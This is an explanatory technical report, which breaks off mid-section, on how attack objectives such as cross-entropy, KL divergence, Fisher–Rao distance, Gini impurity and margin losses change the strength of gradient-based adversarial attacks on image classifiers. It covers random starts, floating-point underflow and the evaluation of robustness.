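# How the choice of attack objective changes the strength of adversarial attacks on image classifiers

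## The attack problem and how attack strength is measured

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly so that the classifier labels it wrongly. Often a person cannot tell the two images apart. Researchers mostly use these attacks to test classifiers, and they publish the share of images a classifier still labels correctly under attack as a measure of its robustness. The attacks usually find the change by maximising some function of the altered image, called the attack objective or the attack's loss function. There are several objectives to choose from, and a weak one leaves errors undiscovered, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

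### Classifiers, logits and the perturbation budget

A classifier here is a neural network that takes an image $x$ and produces one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

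The attacker may only change the image $x$ by a limited amount, the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. A norm measures the size of the change $\delta = x' - x$, where $x'$ is the altered image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the general form $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The L1 norm ($p=1$) adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$.

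Suppose an attack shifts 100 pixel values by 0.01 each, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The change has an L1 norm of 1, an L2 norm of 0.1 and an L∞ norm of 0.01. Changing one pixel from black to white gives 1 under all three norms. Interpreting a perturbation budget therefore requires knowing both the norm and the pixel scale, since some papers use a scale of 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner caution that no norm perfectly matches what people perceive as similar.

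### From a yes-or-no goal to an objective

For an image $x$ with true class $y$, the attacker's real goal is an image $x'$ that satisfies

$$\arg\max_k z_k(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon,$$

and whose pixel values are all still valid. The trouble is the first condition, which is either true or false. Nudge a few pixels of a correctly labelled image and the label almost always stays what it was. Only at the boundary between two classes does it jump. The gradient of the label is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jump, and an optimiser that follows gradients has no direction to follow.

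Attackers get around this by maximising a smoother function of the logits in its place, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call a surrogate:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(z(x'), y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

This $L$ is the attack objective. The traditional choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Most classifiers already minimise this loss in training. A margin objective is instead the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class.

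Carlini and Wagner did not fix a budget in advance but looked for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. In that setting, a better objective reduces the average distance between the original and altered images, whereas with a fixed budget it causes more errors.

### One step of projected gradient descent

The usual way to solve the fixed-budget problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard test. Under an L∞ budget one step is

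$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection back into the allowed set.

If a pixel's original value is 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, its final value can be anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose earlier steps have moved it to 107 and the step size is 2. The attack first computes the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel value. If the gradient for this pixel is positive, its sign is +1, and the step moves the pixel to 109. This exceeds the budget, so the projection sets it to 108. A pixel that started at 3 can decrease by at most 3, because the projection also keeps values from falling below 0.

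Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy justified keeping only the sign of the gradient in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that the objective is roughly linear close to the image, so its change is roughly the sum of each pixel's gradient times that pixel's shift. When no pixel may shift by more than $\varepsilon$, this sum is largest if every pixel shifts by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by its gradient's sign, however small the gradient is. The objective then increases by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so shifts too small to see can together change the label.

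Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to build the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the clean image. FGSM takes little compute, but the linear approximation gets worse farther from that image. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps and clips the result after each one. BIM starts at the clean image, whereas PGD usually starts at a randomly perturbed copy of it. Croce and Hein use the name PGD with or without the random start, so an experiment's settings are a better guide to where the attack starts than its name.

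Because the starting point is random, running the attack several times can find errors that a single run misses. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of a few images and found that the final cross-entropy values clustered tightly. Even so, on their defended network for handwritten digits, increasing the number of 100-step runs from one to 20 lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%.

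### Datasets and adversarial training

Most comparisons use two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains grey-scale images of handwritten digits, and the usual L∞ budget is 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. This is a large change, but the digits stay readable because nearly all the pixels are black or white. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and the usual L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, 4/255 is common.

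An undefended classifier, meaning one trained only on ordinary images, usually loses most of its accuracy under attack. Mądry and colleagues' undefended MNIST network labelled 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single FGSM step at the usual budget.

Adversarial training is the main defence. The developer attacks the network during training and trains it on the resulting images, which amounts to solving

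$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

with an attack on the inside and ordinary training of the weights $\theta$ on the outside. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version with FGSM and cut an MNIST network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Resistance to FGSM can be deceptive, though. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large budget had no robustness to PGD. When they trained with PGD instead, their MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8%.

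### What the attacker aims for and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is harder. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Robustness tests usually count any wrong label as a success, although some of them search for one by trying several target labels in turn.

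In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change to the image on a different network and hopes that it also fools the target. Transfer attacks can be much weaker. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, and seven steps of white-box PGD reduced this to 50.0%. The same attack reduced it only to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy of the network, and to 86.0% when computed on an undefended copy. For this reason, most comparisons of objectives use white-box attacks.

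### Success rate, robust accuracy and the worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower figure. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that end up with a wrong label. If the tester attacks only images that the classifier labelled correctly to begin with, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate}).$$

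A clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% thus correspond to a success rate of about 47.5%. Some papers divide by all test images instead, so their success rate also counts images that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

A failed attack does not show that an image is safe, because a better search might still find a perturbation that causes a wrong label. None of these methods is guaranteed to find one even where it exists, as Kurakin and colleagues note about their own. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The bound can be very loose if the model has gradient masking, meaning that its gradients are useless to an attack although the model is not robust.

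Running several attacks and taking the per-image worst case can tighten the bound. An image then counts as robust only if every attack on it fails. Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly, but one attack fools it on images 1 and 2 and another on images 2 and 3. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 80%, and the worst case is 70%. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks by Croce and Hein, combines its results this way.

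Even an attack that is weaker overall can contribute. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of choosing the steps: Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's version of PGD with an automatic step size, and their own method, ReACG. On one defended CIFAR-10 classifier, APGD was stronger, reducing robust accuracy to 69.42%, compared with 70.10% for ReACG. But ReACG still fooled the classifier on some images where APGD had failed.

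### Why a higher objective value need not mean more errors

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, but the predicted label also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. If the classifier gives one image probabilities of 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, it is right, and the cross-entropy is 0.80. If it gives another image probabilities of 0.48, 0.52 and 0, it is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.73. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the first image, even though only the second is misclassified.

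More generally, with ten classes, a cross-entropy below 0.69 means that the predicted label is right, because the true class has more than half the probability. A value above 2.30 means that it is wrong, because the true class has less than a tenth. Between these values, the label can be right or wrong. A margin objective avoids this ambiguity because it is positive exactly when some wrong class has the highest logit. Croce and Hein cite this direct link to the decision as an advantage of the margin over cross-entropy.

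An attack can also raise the average objective over a test set without causing any new errors, by pushing images that are already misclassified further from the true class.

Some objectives do not push inputs towards a wrong label. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) attacked a toy two-class classifier, once with cross-entropy and once with Gini impurity, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. Cross-entropy pushed points across the boundary into the other class, while Gini impurity tended to push them to the boundary itself, where the classifier was most uncertain. To bring accuracy down to 50%, they used an L∞ budget of 1.2 with cross-entropy and 5 with Gini impurity.

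### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Different objectives have values on different scales, so the only sensible way to compare them is by the errors they produce. Those errors also depend on the optimiser, the perturbation budget and the number of steps. Croce and Hein's averages over 43 classifiers trained for L∞ robustness show how easily the optimiser's effect can be mistaken for the objective's. They tested cross-entropy, the margin and the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by another gap between logits.

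| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The figures are average robust accuracies, so lower means a stronger attack. The margin and DLR objectives are practically tied with PGD, but DLR is stronger by almost one percentage point with APGD. Someone who ran the margin with PGD and DLR with APGD might attribute the whole 1.89-point gap to the objective, when about half comes from the optimiser.

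Yamamura and colleagues' results suggest the same caution on larger images. With DLR and 100 steps in both cases, replacing APGD with ReACG lowered the robust accuracy of one ImageNet classifier from 54.90% to 53.38%. The number of steps can also reverse a ranking. On CIFAR classifiers, ReACG typically beat its predecessor, ACG, up to about 200 steps and lost to it from 400. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker whose budget allows every pixel to move by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, so every objective succeeds with a budget that large.

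### The puzzle of cross-entropy

Granese and colleagues compared four functions of the softmax probabilities as attack objectives on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. They found that cross-entropy produced more successful adversarial examples than Gini impurity, KL divergence or Fisher–Rao distance.

Cross-entropy is stronger than objectives that use the logits in some tests and weaker in others. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD for 100 steps on defended classifiers with the same step sizes, changing only the objective. On all five MNIST classifiers, cross-entropy was stronger than both the margin and DLR, by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the margin was stronger than cross-entropy on 12 of 15 classifiers. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, however, cross-entropy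 was stronger, reducing accuracy to 45.8% after 20 steps, compared with 46.8% after 30 steps with a margin objective.

Cross-entropy is not always the strongest objective against undefended classifiers either. When Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest change that would make an undefended MNIST network output a target label, cross-entropy succeeded every time but needed an L2 change about a quarter larger than the best margin objective did. So cross-entropy can be either the strongest or the weakest objective in a comparison, and whether the classifier has a defence is not enough to predict which.

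## Objectives that use the predicted probabilities

Cross-entropy, KL divergence, Fisher–Rao distance and Gini impurity all depend on the perturbed image only through its softmax probabilities. Write $p$ for the probabilities on the clean image, $p'$ for those on the perturbed image and $y$ for the true class. The definitions that Granese and colleagues used are then:

| Objective | Formula | Needs the true label | Needs the clean prediction |
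|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p'_y$ | yes | no |
| KL divergence | $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/p'_i)$ | no | yes |
| Fisher–Rao distance | $2\arccos\left(\sum_i \sqrt{p_i p'_i}\right)$ | no | yes |
| Gini impurity | $1-\sqrt{\sum_i p_i'^2}$ | no | no |

*A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general form of cross-entropy, as an average over the true distribution of the label given the image. When each image in a dataset has exactly one label, this average reduces to the formula in the table.

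### Why the logit gradient is enough

PGD needs the gradient of the objective with respect to each pixel value $x'_j$. The chain rule splits it into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_j} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x'_j}$$

The second factor describes how the network's logits respond to the pixel, and it is the same for every objective. At a given image, the objectives can therefore differ only in the first factor, the gradient with respect to the logits, which has one number per class. The attack tries to raise a class's logit if its number is positive and lower it if the number is negative.

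For softmax, $\partial p'_i/\partial z_k$ equals $p'_k(1-p'_k)$ when $i=k$ and $-p'_i p'_k$ otherwise. Raising one logit increases that class's probability and lowers every other class's probability in proportion to its current value. Adding the same number to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the entries of each gradient below sum to zero.

The definitions of the objectives come from the papers. Unless a source is named, the logit gradients, numerical examples and conclusions below were derived from those definitions for this report.

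### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy rewards one thing, a low probability for the true class. Since $-\log p'_y = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_k} = p'_k - e_k,$$

where $e$ is the one-hot true label, with 1 for the true class and 0 for all others.

Suppose there are three classes, the first of them true, and a clean image has probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The gradient is (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02), so the attack lowers the true class's logit and raises the other two. The gradient component for class 2 is four times that for class 3 because class 2 has four times the probability. The gradient is also a weighted sum of directions, one for each wrong class, that raise that class's logit and lower the true class's. Each direction is weighted by the wrong class's current probability. Cross-entropy therefore concentrates on the most likely wrong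 class when one stands out, and acts on several when they are about equally likely.

Now suppose that the attack has crossed the decision boundary and the predicted probabilities are (0.30, 0.65, 0.05). The classifier already outputs class 2, but the gradient, (−0.70, 0.65, 0.05), still points away from the true class and is larger than before. More steps therefore move the image further into the wrong region. In a fixed-budget test, the only drawback is the extra compute.

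### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far the prediction on the perturbed image has moved from the prediction on the clean one. It is large when classes that had a high probability lose it. Where they lose it to hardly matters, and neither does the true label. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{KL}}}{\partial z_k} = p'_k - p_k.$$

This is the cross-entropy gradient with the clean prediction in place of the true label. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) presents both attacks as maximising a divergence between a reference distribution and the prediction on the perturbed image. Ordinary adversarial training uses the one-hot label as the reference. Their method replaces it with the model's current prediction, a "virtual" label, so that it can compute perturbations for unlabelled training images.

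If the clean prediction $p$ is confident and correct, it is almost the same as the one-hot label $e$. The two gradients differ by $p - e$, which stays constant throughout the attack and is small when $p_y$ is close to 1. For a clean prediction of (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) and a perturbed one of (0.60, 0.37, 0.03), the cross-entropy gradient is (−0.40, 0.37, 0.03) and the KL gradient is (−0.38, 0.355, 0.025). Under an L∞ budget, where only the sign of each pixel's gradient matters, the two attacks would take nearly the same step from there.

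An attack that starts at the clean image, as FGSM and BIM do, cannot use KL in exact arithmetic. On the clean image $p' = p$, so every entry of the KL gradient is zero. The pixel gradients are then zero as well, the sign function returns zero, and the image does not change. On a computer, rounding may leave tiny non-zero values, which the sign function turns into full-sized steps in more or less arbitrary directions.

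### The small random start in TRADES

The best-known use of a KL attack is in a training method, TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error into its errors on clean images and its boundary error, the share of images that it labels correctly but that lie within the budget of a decision boundary. The training loss has a term for each:

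$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. The first term trains the network to classify clean images correctly. The second penalises the network when a perturbation can change its output, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. Zhang and colleagues point out that the second term can also be computed on unlabelled images, because it does not involve $y$.

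They wrote the inner objective as a general loss and used cross-entropy between the two predictions in their experiments, whereas later papers describe it as KL. The difference doesn't affect the attack. Cross-entropy between $p$ and $p'$ is $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$ plus the entropy of $p$, which is fixed because the attack changes only $x'$. The two versions therefore have the same gradient, which is zero at the start.

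Zhang and colleagues note that the clean image is a global minimum of the inner objective, where its gradient is zero. They therefore add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel value before the first step. On CIFAR-10, they then take ten steps of size 0.007 within a budget of 0.031. The noise is only about a thirtieth of the budget, but it only has to make the gradient non-zero, because the first signed step then moves each pixel by 0.007, however small its gradient.

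The attack library torchattacks implements the same procedure for testing. Its function accepts labels but never uses them. It computes the clean prediction once, adds the 0.001 noise, and at each step moves along the sign of the gradient of the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions. By default it takes ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

Zhang and colleagues also note that one can swap the two predictions in the inner term. With KL, this gives a different objective, $\text{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)$, whose gradient is $p'_k\left(\log(p'_k/p_k) - \text{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)\right)$. This gradient is also zero on the clean image, so the attack still needs a random start.

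Under a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, a network trained with TRADES kept 56.61% accuracy, compared with 47.04% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. This supports using KL in training, but it is weak evidence for using KL in testing, where an attack has to find errors wherever they exist rather than supply useful training examples.

### Which way a KL attack climbs

The random start determines more than whether the attack moves. Because the first derivative of KL vanishes at the clean image, the second derivative determines which perturbations change the prediction most. An earlier paper on the same training method, *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), makes this explicit. For a small perturbation $r$,

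$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Under an L2 budget the best $r$ then lies along the dominant eigenvector of $H$, the direction in which KL curves upwards most steeply.

Calculating $H$ for an image with thousands of pixel values would take a lot of computation, so the paper avoids it. The method moves the image a tiny distance $\xi$ along a random direction $d$, computes the gradient there and divides by $\xi$. Since the gradient at the clean image is zero, the result is approximately $Hd$. Rescaling this vector to unit length and using it as the next $d$ brings $d$ closer to the dominant eigenvector each time, provided that the first $d$ was not exactly perpendicular to that eigenvector. The first step of a KL attack after a small random start is almost the same calculation, except that under an L∞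 budget PGD takes the sign of each gradient component instead of rescaling the gradient.

An eigenvector, however, fixes a line and not which way to go along it. To second order, $r$ and $-r$ change the prediction equally, even if one makes the classifier doubt the right answer and the other makes it more certain. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) works this out for a linear classifier with two classes. There are two best perturbations, one on each side, pointing in exactly opposite directions. For small enough budgets the one that lowers confidence gives the higher KL, but the difference is only of third order:

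$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,p_1 p_2\,(p_1 - p_2)\,\varepsilon^3\|w\|^3,$$

where class 1 is the predicted class and $w$ is the classifier's weight vector.

Suppose that the predicted class has a probability of 0.90 and the budget lets the attack shift the difference between the two logits by up to 1 in either direction. Lowering the difference by 1 reduces the probability to 0.77 and gives a KL of 0.059, while raising it by 1 increases the probability to 0.96 and gives a KL of 0.035. A search over all allowed perturbations would therefore lower the difference, but PGD follows the gradient from its starting point. If the noise happens to raise the predicted class's probability slightly, then $p'_k - p_k$ is positive for that class, and each later step raises the probability further. The attack then leaves the classifier more confident than before.

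The same thing happens in the three-class example, where the probabilities start at (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). If the noise raises the second logit by 0.01 and leaves the others alone, the KL gradient becomes about (−0.00072, 0.00074, −0.00002), and the attack moves the prediction toward class 2. If the noise lowers that logit by 0.01 instead, all three components change sign, and the attack begins by making the model more confident in the correct class. An attack that uses cross-entropy lowers the true class's logit in both cases.

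In the linear two-class model, symmetric noise lands on the wrong side half the time. A larger budget does not help, but restarts do. With five independent starts, the chance that all of them land on the wrong side is 1 in 32. The one-half rate may not apply to deep networks, because they are not linear and a start with larger noise can land where the second-order approximation no longer holds. Testers who use KL should still run it from several starting points or take the first step with cross-entropy.

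This may help explain why cross-entropy beat KL in the comparison by Granese and colleagues. Their L∞ tests included FGSM and BIM, which start exactly where KL has no gradient. On a confident and correct prediction, KL's gradient points almost the same way as cross-entropy's once the attack has moved in the right direction, so a good part of the gap probably comes from the start of the attack. Numerical saturation of the softmax may also contribute. Granese and colleagues find the result unsurprising because the classifiers had been trained with cross-entropy, but that can't be the whole explanation.

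### Fisher–Rao distance

Fisher–Rao distance also measures how far the prediction has moved, but it treats the two predictions symmetrically. Taking the square root of every probability turns each prediction into a vector of length 1, and the sum in the formula, $s = \sum_i \sqrt{p_i p'_i}$, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The distance is twice that angle, so it is zero for identical predictions. Unlike KL, it has an upper limit, $\pi$, which it reaches when no class has nonzero probability in both predictions.

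Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, derived this closed form for softmax classifiers, along with a simpler one for two classes:

$$d = 2\left|\arctan\left(e^{h'/2}\right) - \arctan\left(e^{h/2}\right)\right|$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the differences between the two logits on the clean and perturbed images. Because of the absolute value, the distance plotted against $h'$ forms a V with its point at $h' = h$, where the attack starts. The attack has no slope to follow at that point. If the clean probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the slope is −0.3 on one side and +0.3 on the other.

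For any number of classes the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{FR}}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{s\,p'_k - \sqrt{p_k\,p'_k}}{\sqrt{1-s^2}}.$$

On the clean image $s = 1$, and both the numerator and the denominator are zero, so a program that evaluates the formula there will divide zero by zero unless it handles that case separately. This objective therefore needs a random start too, though for a slightly different reason from KL. KL's gradient is zero at the clean image, while Fisher–Rao distance comes to a point there, so its gradient is undefined.

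Close to the clean image, KL divergence and Fisher–Rao distance are nearly interchangeable as attack objectives. Picot and colleagues prove that KL equals half the squared Fisher–Rao distance plus third-order terms. The gradient of half the squared distance is the distance times its own gradient, so the gradients of KL and the distance point the same way to leading order. After a very small random start, both objectives therefore give practically the same first signed step and carry the same risk of moving the image in the wrong direction.

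Farther from the clean prediction they differ, but only slightly if that prediction is confident and correct. In the limit where $p$ is the one-hot true label, the Fisher–Rao gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $\sqrt{p'_y/(1-p'_y)}$, which changes its length but not its direction. In the three-class example, where the clean prediction is only 90% confident, the Fisher–Rao gradient at (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) is about (−0.456, 0.444, 0.012). As with cross-entropy, it mainly moves the image from class 1 towards class 2.

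Picot and colleagues used the Fisher–Rao distance as the PGD objective during training, in a method that otherwise resembles TRADES. With the same network and training settings on CIFAR-10, Fisher–Rao training gave a robust accuracy of 51.45% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.47% for KL training, averaged over five runs. On MNIST the figures were 94.44% and 94.27%, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. Because these results compare networks trained in different ways, they don't show which objective finds more errors in a fixed network.

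### Gini impurity

Gini impurity uses neither the label nor the clean prediction, and rewards only an even spread of probability. With $K$ classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $1 - 1/\sqrt{K}$, when all classes are equally likely. For ten classes, the maximum is 0.684.

The textbook form is $1 - \sum_i p_i'^2$, the chance that two labels drawn at random from $p'$ differ. Its maximum for ten classes is 0.9, so values from papers that use different forms are not comparable. The attack is the same with either form, because both decrease as the length of the vector $p'$ increases, so the same images maximise them. Their gradients differ only by a positive factor, which does not affect signed steps.

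Write $n^2 = \sum_i p_i'^2$. In the form with the square root, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{Gini}}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{p'_k\,(n^2 - p'_k)}{n}.$$

The attack raises the logits of classes whose probability is below $n^2$ and lowers the logits of those above it. The most probable class is never below $n^2$, because $n^2$ is a weighted average of the probabilities. Maximizing Gini impurity therefore always lowers the logit of whichever class is currently most probable, unless the gradient is zero.

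On a correctly classified image, the true class has the highest predicted probability, so Gini impurity initially behaves much like cross-entropy. At probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), its gradient is about (−0.083, 0.065, 0.018). Its gradient shrinks as the image approaches the decision boundary. At (0.55, 0.43, 0.02), it is about (−0.049, 0.036, 0.013), while the cross-entropy gradient has grown to (−0.45, 0.43, 0.02). Gini impurity needs no random start because its formula doesn't depend on the clean image.

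After the boundary the two objectives pull in opposite directions:

| Objective | At the clean image, (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | Past the boundary, (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02) | (−0.70, 0.65, 0.05) |
| KL divergence | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.60, 0.57, 0.03) |
| Fisher–Rao distance | undefined | (−0.456, 0.444, 0.012) |
| Gini impurity | (−0.083, 0.065, 0.018) | (0.090, −0.122, 0.032) |

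At predicted probabilities of (0.30, 0.65, 0.05), the model already misclassifies the image as class 2. Maximizing Gini impurity then lowers the logit of class 2 and raises that of the true class, which works to undo the misclassification.

With two classes, Gini impurity is highest when both probabilities are 0.5, which is at the decision boundary. This explains why Gini attacks gathered points there in the toy problem of Granese and colleagues, and suggests why accuracy fell only to 50% even with the larger budget. Once the points are on the boundary, which side each falls on is close to chance, and a larger budget should not change that.

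The step size can then determine whether an attack counts as a success. Suppose the true class leads by 1.2 in the logits and each signed step changes the lead by 0.5. The lead falls to 0.7, 0.2 and then −0.3, where the image is misclassified. After that, it alternates between 0.2 and −0.3. An attack that returns its last image therefore fails after ten steps and succeeds after eleven. Keeping the first misclassified image instead of the last one avoids this problem in tests with Gini impurity.

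With three or more classes, the attack does not stop at a tie between the two most probable classes. At (0.475, 0.475, 0.05) the gradient is about (−0.015, −0.015, 0.030), so the attack lowers the top two classes and raises class 3. It moves along the boundary towards the point where all classes are equally likely. Many wrong labels lie close to that point, and an attack may well finish on one of them. But swapping the probabilities of any two classes leaves Gini impurity unchanged, so the objective does not favour a wrong label over the right one.

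### Images that the classifier already gets wrong

Because KL, Fisher–Rao distance and Gini impurity ignore the true label, attacks that use them can also correct a misclassification. Suppose that class 1 is true but the clean prediction is (0.04, 0.94, 0.02), and that a KL attack has reached (0.10, 0.87, 0.03). The KL gradient is (0.06, −0.07, 0.01), and following it moves the image away from the wrong label and mostly towards the right one. The gradients of Fisher–Rao distance and Gini impurity have the same signs for all three classes. The cross-entropy gradient is (−0.90, 0.87, 0.03), and following it preserves the error.

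Correcting errors in this way can inflate the measured robustness. For example, suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 test images right, and a KL attack fools it on 60 of those but corrects two of the five original errors. Accuracy on the attacked images is then 37%, although only 35 images were classified correctly both before and after the attack. A tester can avoid this by attacking only the correctly classified images and counting the rest as errors.

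## Objectives that use the logits, and why cross-entropy can stall

Maximizing cross-entropy pushes an image away from its true class, but on a very confident classifier the gradient can become too small for a computer to represent. The entries of the gradient with respect to the logits, $p'_y - 1$ for the true class and $p'_i$ for each wrong class, all approach 0 as $p'_y$ approaches 1. PGD's signed steps use only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic its small size would not affect them. In floating-point arithmetic, however, the gradient can round to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to step in.

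### Where 32-bit arithmetic loses the gradient

Suppose there are two classes and the true class's logit leads by $\Delta$. Then

$$p'_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

Networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. The computer therefore rounds $1 + e^{-\Delta}$ to exactly 1 when $e^{-\Delta}$ is below $2^{-24}$ (about $6 \times 10^{-8}$), which happens once $\Delta$ exceeds $24 \ln 2 \approx 17$. The true-class entry of the gradient is then exactly zero.

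The wrong class's entry stays nonzero at larger gaps, because 32-bit numbers can be very small if they aren't added to much larger ones. The smallest positive 32-bit number is $2^{-149}$, and an exponential rounds to zero when it falls below half of that, at a gap of about 104. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, put the limit at 103.28, where the exponential equals the smallest positive number. The limits they give for 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are 16.64 and 744.44.

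At a gap of 20, the exact gradient is about $(-2\times10^{-9},\ 2\times10^{-9})$, but the computed one is $(0,\ 2\times10^{-9})$. The attack still changes the image, but only to raise the wrong logit, no longer to lower the true one. At a gap of 110, both entries are zero and the image stays at its starting point. If this happens on every image, the measured robust accuracy is about the same as the clean accuracy.

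### A constant factor can disable the attack

Multiplying all logits by the same positive number leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so the classifier makes the same predictions and is exactly as robust as before. But the cross-entropy gradient can disappear. In this example the first of three classes is the true one:

| Logits | Cross-entropy gradient in 32-bit arithmetic | Margin | DLR |
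|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 1) | (−0.124, 0.118, 0.006) | −2 | −0.4 |
| (60, 40, 10) | (0, $2\times10^{-9}$, $2\times10^{-22}$) | −20 | −0.4 |
| (600, 400, 100) | (0, 0, 0) | −200 | −0.4 |

A developer could therefore block a cross-entropy attack by adding a single multiplication to the network. Croce and Hein tested the reverse, dividing the logits, on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained with a method called neural level sets. They ran 100 steps of PGD with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Without division, nearly every gradient entry was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits was enough to produce a much lower robust accuracy.

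Yu and Xu measured gaps in the thousands between the two highest logits on the same network, so dividing by 1,000 would make a typical gap too small to cause underflow. On a TRADES network the gaps stayed below 10, so underflow can't be what limits cross-entropy there.

The problem first attracted attention with defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant and then removes the division, which leaves the logits much larger than usual. The defence had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced this drop to the large logits entering the softmax. When they shrank the logits and made two other minor changes, a standard attack produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

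### The Carlini–Wagner margin

Another remedy is to leave out the softmax altogether. The margin objective for an untargeted attack is

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

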